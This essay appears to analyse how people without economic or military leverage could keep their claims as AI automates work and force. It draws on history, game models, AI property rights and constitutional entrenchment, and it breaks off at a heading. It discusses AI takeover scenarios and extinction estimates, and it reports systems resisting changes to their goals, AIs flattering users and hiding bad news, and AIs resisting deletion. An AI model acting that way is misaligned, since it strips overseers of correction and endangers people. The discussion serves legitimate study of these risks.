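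Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory quite well. In 1830 farm laborers rioted across southern England and smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform the following year. But the act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm laborers did not get it until 1884.

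In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman examined democratic transitions since 1800 and concluded that deliberate concessions, including those made to prevent revolution, could explain at most a third of them. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to hold on to power and blundered, for example by calling an election they expected to win. Even so, people could take advantage of these mistakes only because they could organize, protest and vote.

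Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model how automation could change the owners' choice between concessions and force. Workers in the model can revolt and confiscate the machines, but a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. The set-up implies that a revolt succeeds if the fraction of potential rebels it needs is below

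θ* = 1 − (w + c)/b,

where w is the wage a worker gives up by joining, c is the other costs of revolting, and b is what a worker gains from taking part in a successful revolt. Automation makes revolt more attractive because b grows with the income of the machines' owners. For illustration, suppose c is zero and b is twice the owners' income per worker. When wages are 60% of all income, workers can overthrow a regime only if it takes no more than 25% of potential rebels to do so. When wages are 40%, the figure rises to 67%, and when they are 20%, to 88%. With a weaker regime to beat, workers need fewer participants, so a higher threshold puts more regimes at risk.

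In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a government that represents only the owners can respond to the threat of revolt by slowing automation, sharing the money or repressing the workers. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output, while keeping workers content costs more as automation advances. For example, if repression costs 15% of output and the payments needed to prevent a revolt rise from 5% to 25%, the government will pay at first and switch to repression later. The economy ends up under repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

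In this model, the government keeps paying when the threat of revolt is very weak, because a small payment is enough. So workers who could barely revolt might escape repression, though they might not receive much.

Judging by history, owners and governments have more choice than the model allows. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, the Mexican state used force when miners feared that machines would take their jobs, while American authorities found ways to compensate coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943. The model also divides society into owners who do no work and workers who own nothing. If most families had a substantial stake in the machines, fewer people would gain from a revolt and fewer owners from a coup.

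### Soldiers

Repression has a high fixed cost in the model partly because it requires an army willing to act against its own citizens. Rulers have always had to worry about whether their soldiers would fight, and how many they needed has depended on technology. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could have weapons made of it. Iron was much more common, so rulers could arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated.

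Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) that railroads made it possible to move and supply armies of millions, and that guided weapons later made such armies less useful. Between these two changes, people often gained rights. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war that had needed both soldiers and munitions workers. Scheve and Stasavage also found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than other countries did.

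But mass armies haven't reliably produced democracy. Prussia conscripted its men but gave the votes of the rich much more weight than those of the poor, and the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history. Military service can strengthen a demand for rights, but people don't lose their rights as soon as the army shrinks. Americans kept the vote when the United States ended the draft in 1973.

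Replacing the remaining soldiers would be a bigger change than ending conscription, because even a small professional army can refuse an order. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots. Insiders at the company that built the robots could also plant hidden instructions in them, or a foreign power could hack them and take control of the army rather than merely disable it.

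### The samurai, Native American nations and the Amish

Japan's samurai lost their military role within a few years. For more than two centuries they had received hereditary stipends as the country's warriors and administrators. In 1873 a new government introduced conscription, and peasants with rifles soon showed they could do the fighting. The stipends took up roughly a third of government revenue, so in 1876 the government forced the samurai to exchange them for bonds. Most received bonds paying about 29 yen a year, less than a laborer could earn, and inflation soon reduced what the money could buy. When samurai in the southwest rebelled in 1877, the conscript army defeated them in less than eight months.

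The men who abolished the stipends were mostly samurai themselves, and they compensated their class with bonds. Many former samurai were well educated and found work as officials, teachers and police officers. Such a recovery would be much harder if machines could do the new jobs too. The bonds also show the risk of replacing wages with a fixed payment, because the recipients had little say when its value fell.

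Native American nations lost far more. In the 18th century, European powers competed for their help in war and the fur trade. By the late 1880s the US Army had defeated nearly all armed resistance, and settlers wanted the land. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into family plots, often of 160 acres, and sell much of what was left to outsiders. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Families also lost many of their plots because they had to sell them to pay debts or couldn't pay the property tax once federal protection expired.

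Many of the act's supporters sincerely believed that private farms would help Native Americans prosper, but their goodwill didn't guarantee good treatment. Treaties didn't guarantee it either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could break a treaty with a Native nation without that nation's consent. Most Native Americans had little power to change this by voting, since Congress didn't make all of them citizens until 1924.

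The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology, have done well without force. They refuse military service and tend not to vote. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who wouldn't pay Social Security taxes for religious reasons. The seizure caused a public outcry, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the tax. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish children could leave school after eighth grade. The Amish population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 now, and they have bought a great deal of farmland.

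The Amish exemptions cost other Americans little, especially since the Amish also give up Social Security benefits. But the samurai's stipends were expensive, and Native nations held tens of millions of acres that voters wanted. Amish farmers also own their land under the same property law as their neighbors, so a government that could seize it could seize the neighbors' farms too, whereas reservations had a separate legal status that Congress could change without alarming other landowners.

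People in a machine economy might therefore be safer if their homes and savings had the same legal protection as the property of AI owners, because a special law for human villages would be easier to repeal. But equal treatment doesn't keep land affordable. Farmland in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has become so expensive that many Amish men there work in construction or small workshops, and some families have moved to cheaper states. The Amish are also an imperfect example of people without leverage, because they pay income and property taxes, and their neighbors buy their furniture and hire their builders.

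### Whether people would keep their position anyway

Governments already support many people who can't strike, including retirees, whose pensions are one of the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. But retirees can still influence governments by voting, and about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 or older did so in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Workers also support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old.

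Leverage alone does not easily explain how societies treat disabled people. People with severe disabilities may be unable to work or vote, but rich countries spend a lot on their care. Much of this support comes from relatives and other voters who care about them, so people with leverage can use it on behalf of people without any. But Nazi Germany murdered disabled people whom it considered a burden, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people during the 20th century, many of them because officials judged them mentally unfit.

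If nobody outside a small group of owners had leverage, everyone else would rely on that group's goodwill. A little goodwill might be enough. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would cost 1% of output. That could burden owners less than supporting pensioners burdens today's taxpayers. Keeping land for people could cost owners more, because the machine economy might have more valuable uses for that land as it grew.

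#### What votes can still decide

AI doesn't take away anyone's right to vote, and a majority could vote to tax machines or reserve work for people. This is the best reason to doubt that people would lose their leverage all at once. But Brookings' *AI's Economic Peril to Democracy* argues that extreme inequality would weaken democracy by giving elites more influence. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers whether AGI would concentrate the economy so much that democratic institutions break down, but treats this as an unlikely extreme.

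People could also lose control of decisions while keeping their votes. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure this by counting "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a question if their members agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of those groups is entirely human. If they take three, they can outvote the two people on every question.

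Moon and Boudreaux also describe how an AI could influence a committee without having a seat on it, by choosing which options the members see. Suppose a town council wants to cut the cost of its nursing home, and its AI adviser presents three plans that all replace the night staff with robots. The council still decides, but nobody has asked whether it would rather raise taxes by $20 a household. Councils have the same problem when human officials draft their options, but it would be more serious if nobody on the council could understand the budget without the AI.

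*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that governments might neglect a slow loss of human skill because visible crises keep taking up their attention. In Sahoo's simulation, people pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they can formally contest AI decisions and set aside some attention for important long-term problems. These figures come from a simplified model, not data on real governments, so they aren't much use as forecasts. Still, a right to overrule an AI plausibly becomes less useful when few people know enough to exercise it.

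#### If AI does what people tell it

The most common objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that its argument requires misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what the people in charge of it intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI is aligned, its owners will keep the income it earns and have truthful advisers to warn them if they are losing control. The US and China have few leading AI companies, so a few dozen people could probably agree to avoid a race that would ruin them all. The essay considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power despite aligned AI than that a few people take most of the power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* announcement makes a similar objection, but still worries that AI could help some people seize power.

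The essay does sketch one way everyone might lose. Companies compete to sell AIs that flatter users and play down bad news, and people come to think it's fine for AIs to spend a growing share of resources on their own goals. The few who object invest less in AI and fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the danger more seriously and says all the known solutions seem horrible.

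Whether power ends up with machines or with a few thousand human owners matters less for human-only industries than it may seem. In either case, nurses can't strike effectively, and their patients can't make anyone fund the hospital. But human owners might want human nurses for themselves, or might care what happens to everyone else.

Aligned AI could also give ordinary people new leverage by helping them write to their senators and organizing them into large campaigns. This would help as long as elections decide who governs. But an AI can't give its user anything to withhold, such as labor or military service that those in power need. If a landlord wants to sell the last affordable homes in a city to a data-center company, a tenant's AI can write an excellent objection, but the landlord's AI can answer it just as well. And if the police are robots that obey orders, they will protect whoever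 commands them.

#### Whether people would act in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing how losses reinforce one another but not the conflict and resistance that might stop them. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumor that a sound bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make workers powerless could cause strikes, new parties or bans on automation while most people still have jobs.

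Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept this quietly, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The samurai rebelled four years after conscription began, and by then the government had an army that could beat them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and public opinion that might restrain them. Timing would therefore matter a lot, as it did for the West Coast dockworkers, who made their deal while they could still close the ports.

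## Arrangements that might hold without leverage

The West Coast dockworkers could have closed the ports again if employers had broken their deal. People without leverage would have no way to retaliate, so any promise to them faces a commitment problem. The stronger party may mean what it promises but later gain by breaking its word. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, this problem is why Europe's elites had to offer protesters the vote instead of money.

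The stronger party has a reason to keep its promise as long as

G < C + R + V,

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, C is the cost its victims could impose, R is what it would lose in its dealings with others, and V is how much it cares about the victims. Suppose a company has promised to leave a town alone, and the town's land would be worth $10 million a year to it. If the residents can do $12 million of damage a year by striking, C alone protects them. Once robots do the work and guard the site, C is close to zero. The promise then holds only if the company cares about the residents, if breaking it would scare off lenders or customers, or if the company has no way to take the land. Even then, protection that is enough when the land is worth $10 million may fail when it is worth $1 billion.

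### AI that cares about people or obeys them

An AI system that valued people's welfare would honor their claims even if they could do nothing for it. If such a system ran the police and the courts, it would protect a nurse's home without anyone else having to enforce the nurse's rights. But if the system's values turned out to be wrong, people would have no other way to enforce those rights.

Obedience is a weaker guarantee, because an AI that does exactly what its owner says will respect the nurse's home only as long as the owner wants it to. The nurse still has a commitment problem with the owner, and it is worse than before because the owner no longer needs human police, who might refuse an order.

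It isn't clear how far people could rely on either kind of AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want, and cite tests in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals. Guive Assadi of Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run, is more optimistic about the first advanced AIs. In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi expects them to be fairly easy to align but thinks the values of later ones may drift. Even a small risk of drift would add up. If each generation of AI had a 99% chance of passing on its concern for people to the next, that concern would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.

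The philosopher David Chalmers describes an ideal solution in which we prove that an AI's values are benign and that every system it builds will share them. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Chalmers Reply #2* that even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. But someone would have to enforce those contracts after the younger generation became stronger than the older one.

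People would need to align AI before they lost their leverage, because they can retrain or switch off an AI with the wrong values only while it can't stop them. Even if they succeeded, human-only industries might not survive. An AI that cared mainly about patients' health might replace human nurses as soon as robots made fewer mistakes. It would keep the nurses only if it also cared about what patients wanted or what the work meant to the nurses.

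### Trade between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, look for a safeguard that works even if AI has the wrong values. They would give advanced AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. They aim to protect people, whether or not AI has any welfare of its own.

They begin with a game between people and AIs, treating each side as a single player. For people, attacking means switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means permanently disempowering people. The table shows the payoffs when AIs have no rights, listing the AIs' payoff first.

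| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever people do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people stay peaceful. People also do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

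People might want to attack an AI for ordinary commercial reasons. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, a replacement that shares 80% is worth much more to the owner, and current law lets the owner delete the original. Deletion would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist.

A ban on deleting AIs wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose the ban means that an AI that obeys people gets 1,500 instead of 0, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people still do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if exploiting the AI was worth only 3,999 to people before the ban, no division of that amount works for both sides. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 3,000. And because everything the ban gives to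 AIs comes from people, the AIs would expect people to repeal it.

The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI developing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assume that each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

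This calculation counts a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, and attacking for 5,000 is always better. Peace is better only if the discount is less than 0.06% per deal, which is almost 20% a year with one deal a day but only about 3% a year with one deal a week.

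Even patient players might end up fighting, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, at the latest when AIs become strong enough to threaten people. People would give something up by granting rights to AIs they could still exploit, so doing it then would be a believable sign of good faith.

The biggest doubt, which Salib and Goldstein take seriously, is whether people will have anything to trade. Trade in resources would end once AIs had bought what they wanted, and they think AIs will probably become more efficient than people at every task that AIs value. People would then have only their comparative advantage to rely on. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose sole aim is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for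 the search. If it is short of energy, it won't pay them, because people need energy too and it would do better to take over the world's power supply and let them starve.

A shortage of land would have much the same effect as a shortage of energy, since people need land for food and housing. Trade might also break down well before people ran out of things to sell. If an AI knew that people would have nothing to offer after 1,000 more deals, it could expect a further payoff of only 3,000 from peace and would do better to attack now. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no fixed end.

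They also accept that trade wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses, and that an AI with property rights could use its earnings to become that powerful. So they would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to get human approval before improving themselves, and the law could forbid them to spend money on weapons or political influence. It could also forbid them to get better at certain tasks that people still do best, which would be a new way of reserving work for people. In an emergency, people might be able to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs far more than people. But a plan that relies on this ability still requires people to have some leverage.

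AI rights could also conflict with laws that reserve work for people. If an AI can make a contract with anyone willing, it can offer to nurse a patient for less than a human nurse. A country that wanted both AI rights and human nurses would have to write an exception into the AIs' rights from the start.

### Property rules that AIs need for themselves

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes similar rights but expects them to protect people who have no work to sell. AIs would need secure property to invest and to trade with one another. If some AIs seized people's property, the others would worry that theirs might be next, so R would still protect people after C had disappeared.

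Assadi's example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and could easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly every kind of owner, whereas AIs might be able to target only people.

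*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* objects that an AI that robbed people might not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a farmer doesn't get one for taking eggs from a hen. The page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be disastrous for people. It also gives the example of a city whose laws give mice most of the property. It argues that the human residents would soon find a way around those laws, even if nobody could predict how.

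Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Assadi that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect to become obsolete themselves. An older AI living on its savings would then be in the same position as people, so it would oppose any rule that allowed this. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might refrain from taking property, because the weaker ones could refuse to work for them or wreck their own computers. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs would have more to gain than human conquerors do, since they could run copies of themselves on the computers they captured.

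Assadi's reply works well if the AIs would take property from anyone who is useless, because any AI might become useless itself. But AIs that wanted people's property would have a good reason to take it only from humans, since no AI will ever become human, as long as they trusted one another to stop there.

If Anyone Builds It expects this trust to come from AIs inspecting one another's minds, or from jointly building a new AI that represents them all. Assadi doubts that it would be so easy, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI. Assadi also thinks the comparison with animals is misleading, because people can't negotiate with ants without being able to talk to them, whereas AIs can talk to people. Amazon doesn't seize ice cream from someone selling it on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than the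 seller.

Societies have often robbed one group without much danger to everyone else's property. American slaveholders denied enslaved people any secure right to property for more than two centuries, yet white Americans went on trading and investing. Race determined who was denied that right, so a white merchant had little reason to fear losing his own. Salib and Goldstein mention Edward I of England, who expelled the Jews in 1290. The Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them. Other property owners didn't lose confidence in the king, and Parliament granted him a large new tax that year.

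But robbing one group sometimes hurts others. Salib and Goldstein also quote a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. People might be safer if many AIs had lent them money or rented land from them. But the AIs that seized the land could compensate those lenders and tenants out of what they took.

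Assadi argues that the United States hurt itself by expelling the Cherokees. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, Native Americans would adopt modern farming, which needed less land, and give up most of the land they no longer needed. The Cherokees adopted it and set up a government modeled on the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them anyway, which gave tribes farther west less reason to trust American promises. This may well have made later wars more costly, but the settlers got the land, and land elsewhere in the country remained a safe investment. Even Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers the economically rational one, would have taken most of the Native Americans' land through partly forced sales.

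Tasmania is the worst of Assadi's examples. British colonists killed many of the island's inhabitants and removed most of the survivors, few of whom lived long. Assadi blames the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. AIs may eventually be that far ahead of people, but Assadi hopes that by then both will have lived under the same property law for a long time.

If AIs did think their own property was at risk, even a mild fear could deter them from seizing people's. Suppose people own 5% of an economy that grows by 20% a year, and AIs own the rest. If seizing the 5% made AI owners nervous enough to slow growth to 19%, they would have less after about six years than if they had left it alone. If growth stayed at 20%, the seizure would leave them permanently better off.

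None of this would restrain a single AI that could run the economy alone. Assadi told AXRP that, mainly because of that possibility, the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad would be 5–10% even with AI property rights, and perhaps twice as high without them. These are off-the-cuff guesses, but they show that even a strong supporter doesn't consider property rights a complete solution.

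AIs would have to join the property system while they still needed it, but it is unclear who would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggests that companies would build AIs that willingly hand over most of their earnings, or that the law could give the builder a share. Filan objects that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else it wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi sees property rights as a backup for when later AIs no longer share people's values.

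### Owning capital and controlling it

People can also lose their influence without losing their property. Europe's aristocrats owned much of the land and dominated most governments when industrialization began, so they were well placed to buy factories too. Many did invest in industry, and some of their descendants are still rich, but as a class they lost most of their power. Land became a smaller part of the economy, and much of the new wealth went to people who started with one small factory and reinvested the profits. Aristocrats couldn't have bought a share of every such business. Similarly, people who own shares in today's companies could miss out on firms that AIs start and finance themselves.

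Suppose people begin with 95% of all capital and earn 10% a year on it, while AIs earn 30% on the other 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years people are 17 times richer but own only 11% of the total. If secure property is all that matters, this is a very good outcome, since people could easily afford nurses and concerts. But they would have to count on the owners of the other 89% to leave the rules alone. (The gap in returns isn't inevitable. If people had loyal AI advisers as good as anyone else's, they might invest just as well.)

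In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) therefore ask how much control, as well as how much income, different schemes would give people. The table lists the schemes from least control to most, along with one way each could fail.

| Scheme | What citizens control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy by machine owners | Nothing | The owners change their minds |
| Basic income | Their votes for the government that taxes and regulates companies | The government stops paying |
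| State-owned investment fund | Their votes for a government that is also a shareholder | The government stops answering to citizens |
| Shares for every citizen | Their own dividends and shareholder votes | Courts stop protecting small shareholders |
| Shares plus kill switches | Devices that can shut down some of the machines | The owners of other machines find ways to do without them |

Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year in profit, and a 30% tax on that profit pays for a basic income. If the company moves abroad, the government may lose the $30 billion. If citizens own 30% of the shares instead, they are entitled to 30% of any dividends wherever the company goes, and they can vote against the move. But someone with a hundred-millionth of the votes has little reason to study the question. A state fund could vote for everyone, though citizens would then have to keep control of the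 state.

Kill switches would let people shut down machines much as workers once went on strike. Trammell and Ho offer them as an extreme illustration and warn that a badly designed system would be immensely risky. A hacker or an angry owner might shut down a power station. The switches could also give people less leverage over time. If a tenth of all machines had switches and the number of other machines then grew a hundredfold, people could shut down only about 0.1% of the total.

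Trammell and Ho also consider the view that people need no such control. Rich countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value, and rich taxpayers help enforce this by funding a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat. Machine owners could keep doing the same. But this arrangement lasts only while each owner expects the others to keep to it, and Trammell and Ho point out that a shock could upset it.

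People who received a basic income could spend part of it on voting shares. Many would probably buy too few, because they are used to relying on wages and on a government that needs them. Each purchase would also help protect everyone else by spreading power, but buyers might not take that into account. These are good reasons for the state to hand out shares directly. It would have to do so before a few owners had enough power to refuse voters' demands for it.

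### Rules that are hard to change

A country could also write people's claims into its constitution. Amending the US Constitution requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states, and Germany's constitution forbids amending some of its principles. If a constitution guaranteed every citizen a share of the income from machines, a handful of AI companies couldn't remove that guarantee by persuading one legislature. But Assadi's Alaskan example suggests that even a constitution can't protect a minority if nearly everyone else agrees to take what it owns.

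A constitution also needs people or machines to enforce it. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops forced most of the remaining Cherokees out. Britain's aristocrats lost their constitutional protection without any violence. They could block laws in the House of Lords, and in 1909 they blocked a budget that taxed land. The government then threatened to have the king appoint hundreds of new lords, and in 1911 the Lords gave up most of their veto. Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract can't stop either side from capturing the institutions that enforce it, and the same is true of a constitution.

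AI could make constitutions easier to enforce. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to obey the law. Robot police trained this way would refuse an illegal order from a president or the company that built them. If the training worked and nobody could secretly change it, a constitution might protect people who had no power of their own. But lawmakers would have to write that constitution, and engineers would have to test the robots, before the robots replaced the human police and soldiers who could still stop them.

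Such strict enforcement would make it important to choose the right rules. If a country permanently reserved medical diagnosis for people, nobody could repeal the rule once AI became far better at diagnosis. Entrenching people's votes, homes and income would be safer. Patients could then keep paying for human nurses if they wanted them, and choose a machine to read their scans.

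## Possible settlements, including one in which people keep only the Earth

A constitution could protect people's votes, homes and income without determining how much of the world they owned or how much work they did. They might own most of the machines, live on payments from the machines' owners, or keep some territory while the machine economy took the rest. Any of these could be a settlement if nobody able to overturn it wanted to. The table compares six possibilities, roughly in order of how much people could keep, from most to least.

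| Settlement | What sustains it | Human work that remains | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own most capital and buy human services | Secure property and widespread ownership | Care, teaching, performance and whatever else buyers prefer from a person | AIs' capital grows faster, or courts stop protecting human owners |
| People live on transfers, with a small human sector | A government that can tax machines and still answers to voters | Services that people buy from one another with their payments | The machines' owners move away, or the government stops paying |
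| Reserved trades inside a machine economy | Law, inspection and public sympathy | The occupations that the law lists | Evasion, lobbying, or machines that do the work far better |
| People keep the Earth while machines expand into space | The low cost of sparing the Earth, plus some concern for people or a way to enforce the deal | All work, if the Earth has no advanced AI; otherwise only preferred or reserved work | A fight before the machines can leave, or later indifference to people |
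| People keep smaller enclaves | Slight concern for people, or land that machines don't want | Farming, building and care inside the enclave, if it supplies itself | Rising land values, or an end to outside supplies |
| People keep nothing | The machines' overwhelming strength | None | Nothing that people could do |

A country could combine the first three. Its citizens might own half of the machines, tax the other half and reserve child care for people. But the arrangement could also shift toward those lower in the table. If the capital that AIs own grows faster than the capital that people own, citizens will depend less on dividends and more on taxes. If the government then loses the power to tax, they will depend on goodwill. Growiec and colleagues consider a possible end point in which AIs that have respected human property for years stop doing so, and people's incomes become whatever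 the AIs choose, possibly zero.

Researchers who study these outcomes haven't found one they trust. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the best plan after a 2025 meeting still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and "hope property rights hold". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced another meeting for May 2026, listed what good stable states people might hope to reach as an open question.

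*Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares hoping for property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, expects either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" in which a few oligarchs take everything. The machines would seem to give up much less by leaving people the Earth than by respecting every human claim, because nearly all the energy the machines could use is elsewhere.

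### What the Earth's sunlight is worth

The Sun shines equally in all directions, and the Earth catches only a little of its light. If R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million km), the fraction it intercepts is

πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Imagine that machines surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and leave a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. They give up the same fraction of their energy as a household with an income of $100,000 a year gives up by spending one cent every 220 years.

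The gap wouldn't be quite enough, because the collectors would have to radiate their used energy as infrared heat. If they radiated it evenly, the Earth would absorb more than twice as much heat as it does now, so they would have to aim it elsewhere, or a filter would have to block it.

Machines might also need rock and metal. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an economy short of these materials would give up far more by sparing it than one short of energy. But only a very large economy would run short. Mercury alone contains almost 8 kg of material for every square meter of a complete shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

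### Whether a low cost is low enough

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that superintelligent AIs wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to. An AI that didn't care about people would likewise have no reason to give up even a tiny share of sunlight for them.

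People could offer to pay for the sunlight, but they would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could, just as it didn't guarantee that horses could earn their feed. Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with a modest amount of energy. Companies want AIs that work tenaciously on hard problems, so if one AI were easygoing, they would build a more ambitious one. One such AI would be enough to use up the rest of the sunlight. Nate Soares reaches the same conclusion in *But why would the AI kill us*, which argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all life that came from Earth.

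But Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one reader's estimate, which is more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends it on his own causes. The argument therefore shows only that AIs would have to care about people at least a little to leave them the Earth, and the disagreement is about how likely AIs are to care that much.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is quite plausible that AIs would leave people the Earth. People kill cows because they gain something substantial, but they don't usually destroy weaker creatures for a negligible gain. Christiano guesses that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of whatever weak beings exist. Even a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Carl Shulman, another researcher, broadly agrees.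 *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs could pick up this attitude from the human writing they learn from. Most people wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took little effort and was completely safe.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives rough estimates for AIs that have seized power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they would have such a motive and it would be enough. He still puts the chance of human extinction at 25% and expects about half of all people to die, partly because the AIs might kill many of them to take over. One commenter puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has much evidence, so even two people who accept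 similar arguments can reach very different estimates.

Trade could also give AIs a motive to spare people, though people wouldn't be selling their work. Greenblatt points out that the AIs might eventually meet aliens who cared about people and would pay for their survival. The commenter considers this the most likely reason for AIs to spare anyone, but notes that the aliens would have to want people in particular to survive, and not be satisfied with a trillion other happy beings.

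AIs with only a slight motive to save people might also do so without saving the Earth. Greenblatt imagines AIs that boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. Preserving the Earth might take less than a billionth of all the resources the AIs could ever reach, while keeping people only as computer simulations might take a trillionth. An AI willing to give up very few resources would have a reason to choose the simulations. An AI might also care about something only loosely like people, and prefer to use the sunlight for that instead.

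If people stay in control of the AIs, sparing the Earth is much easier to imagine. According to a comment under *On Eating the Sun*, under any vaguely democratic system the vast majority of people would probably want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies.

### Enclaves, or nothing

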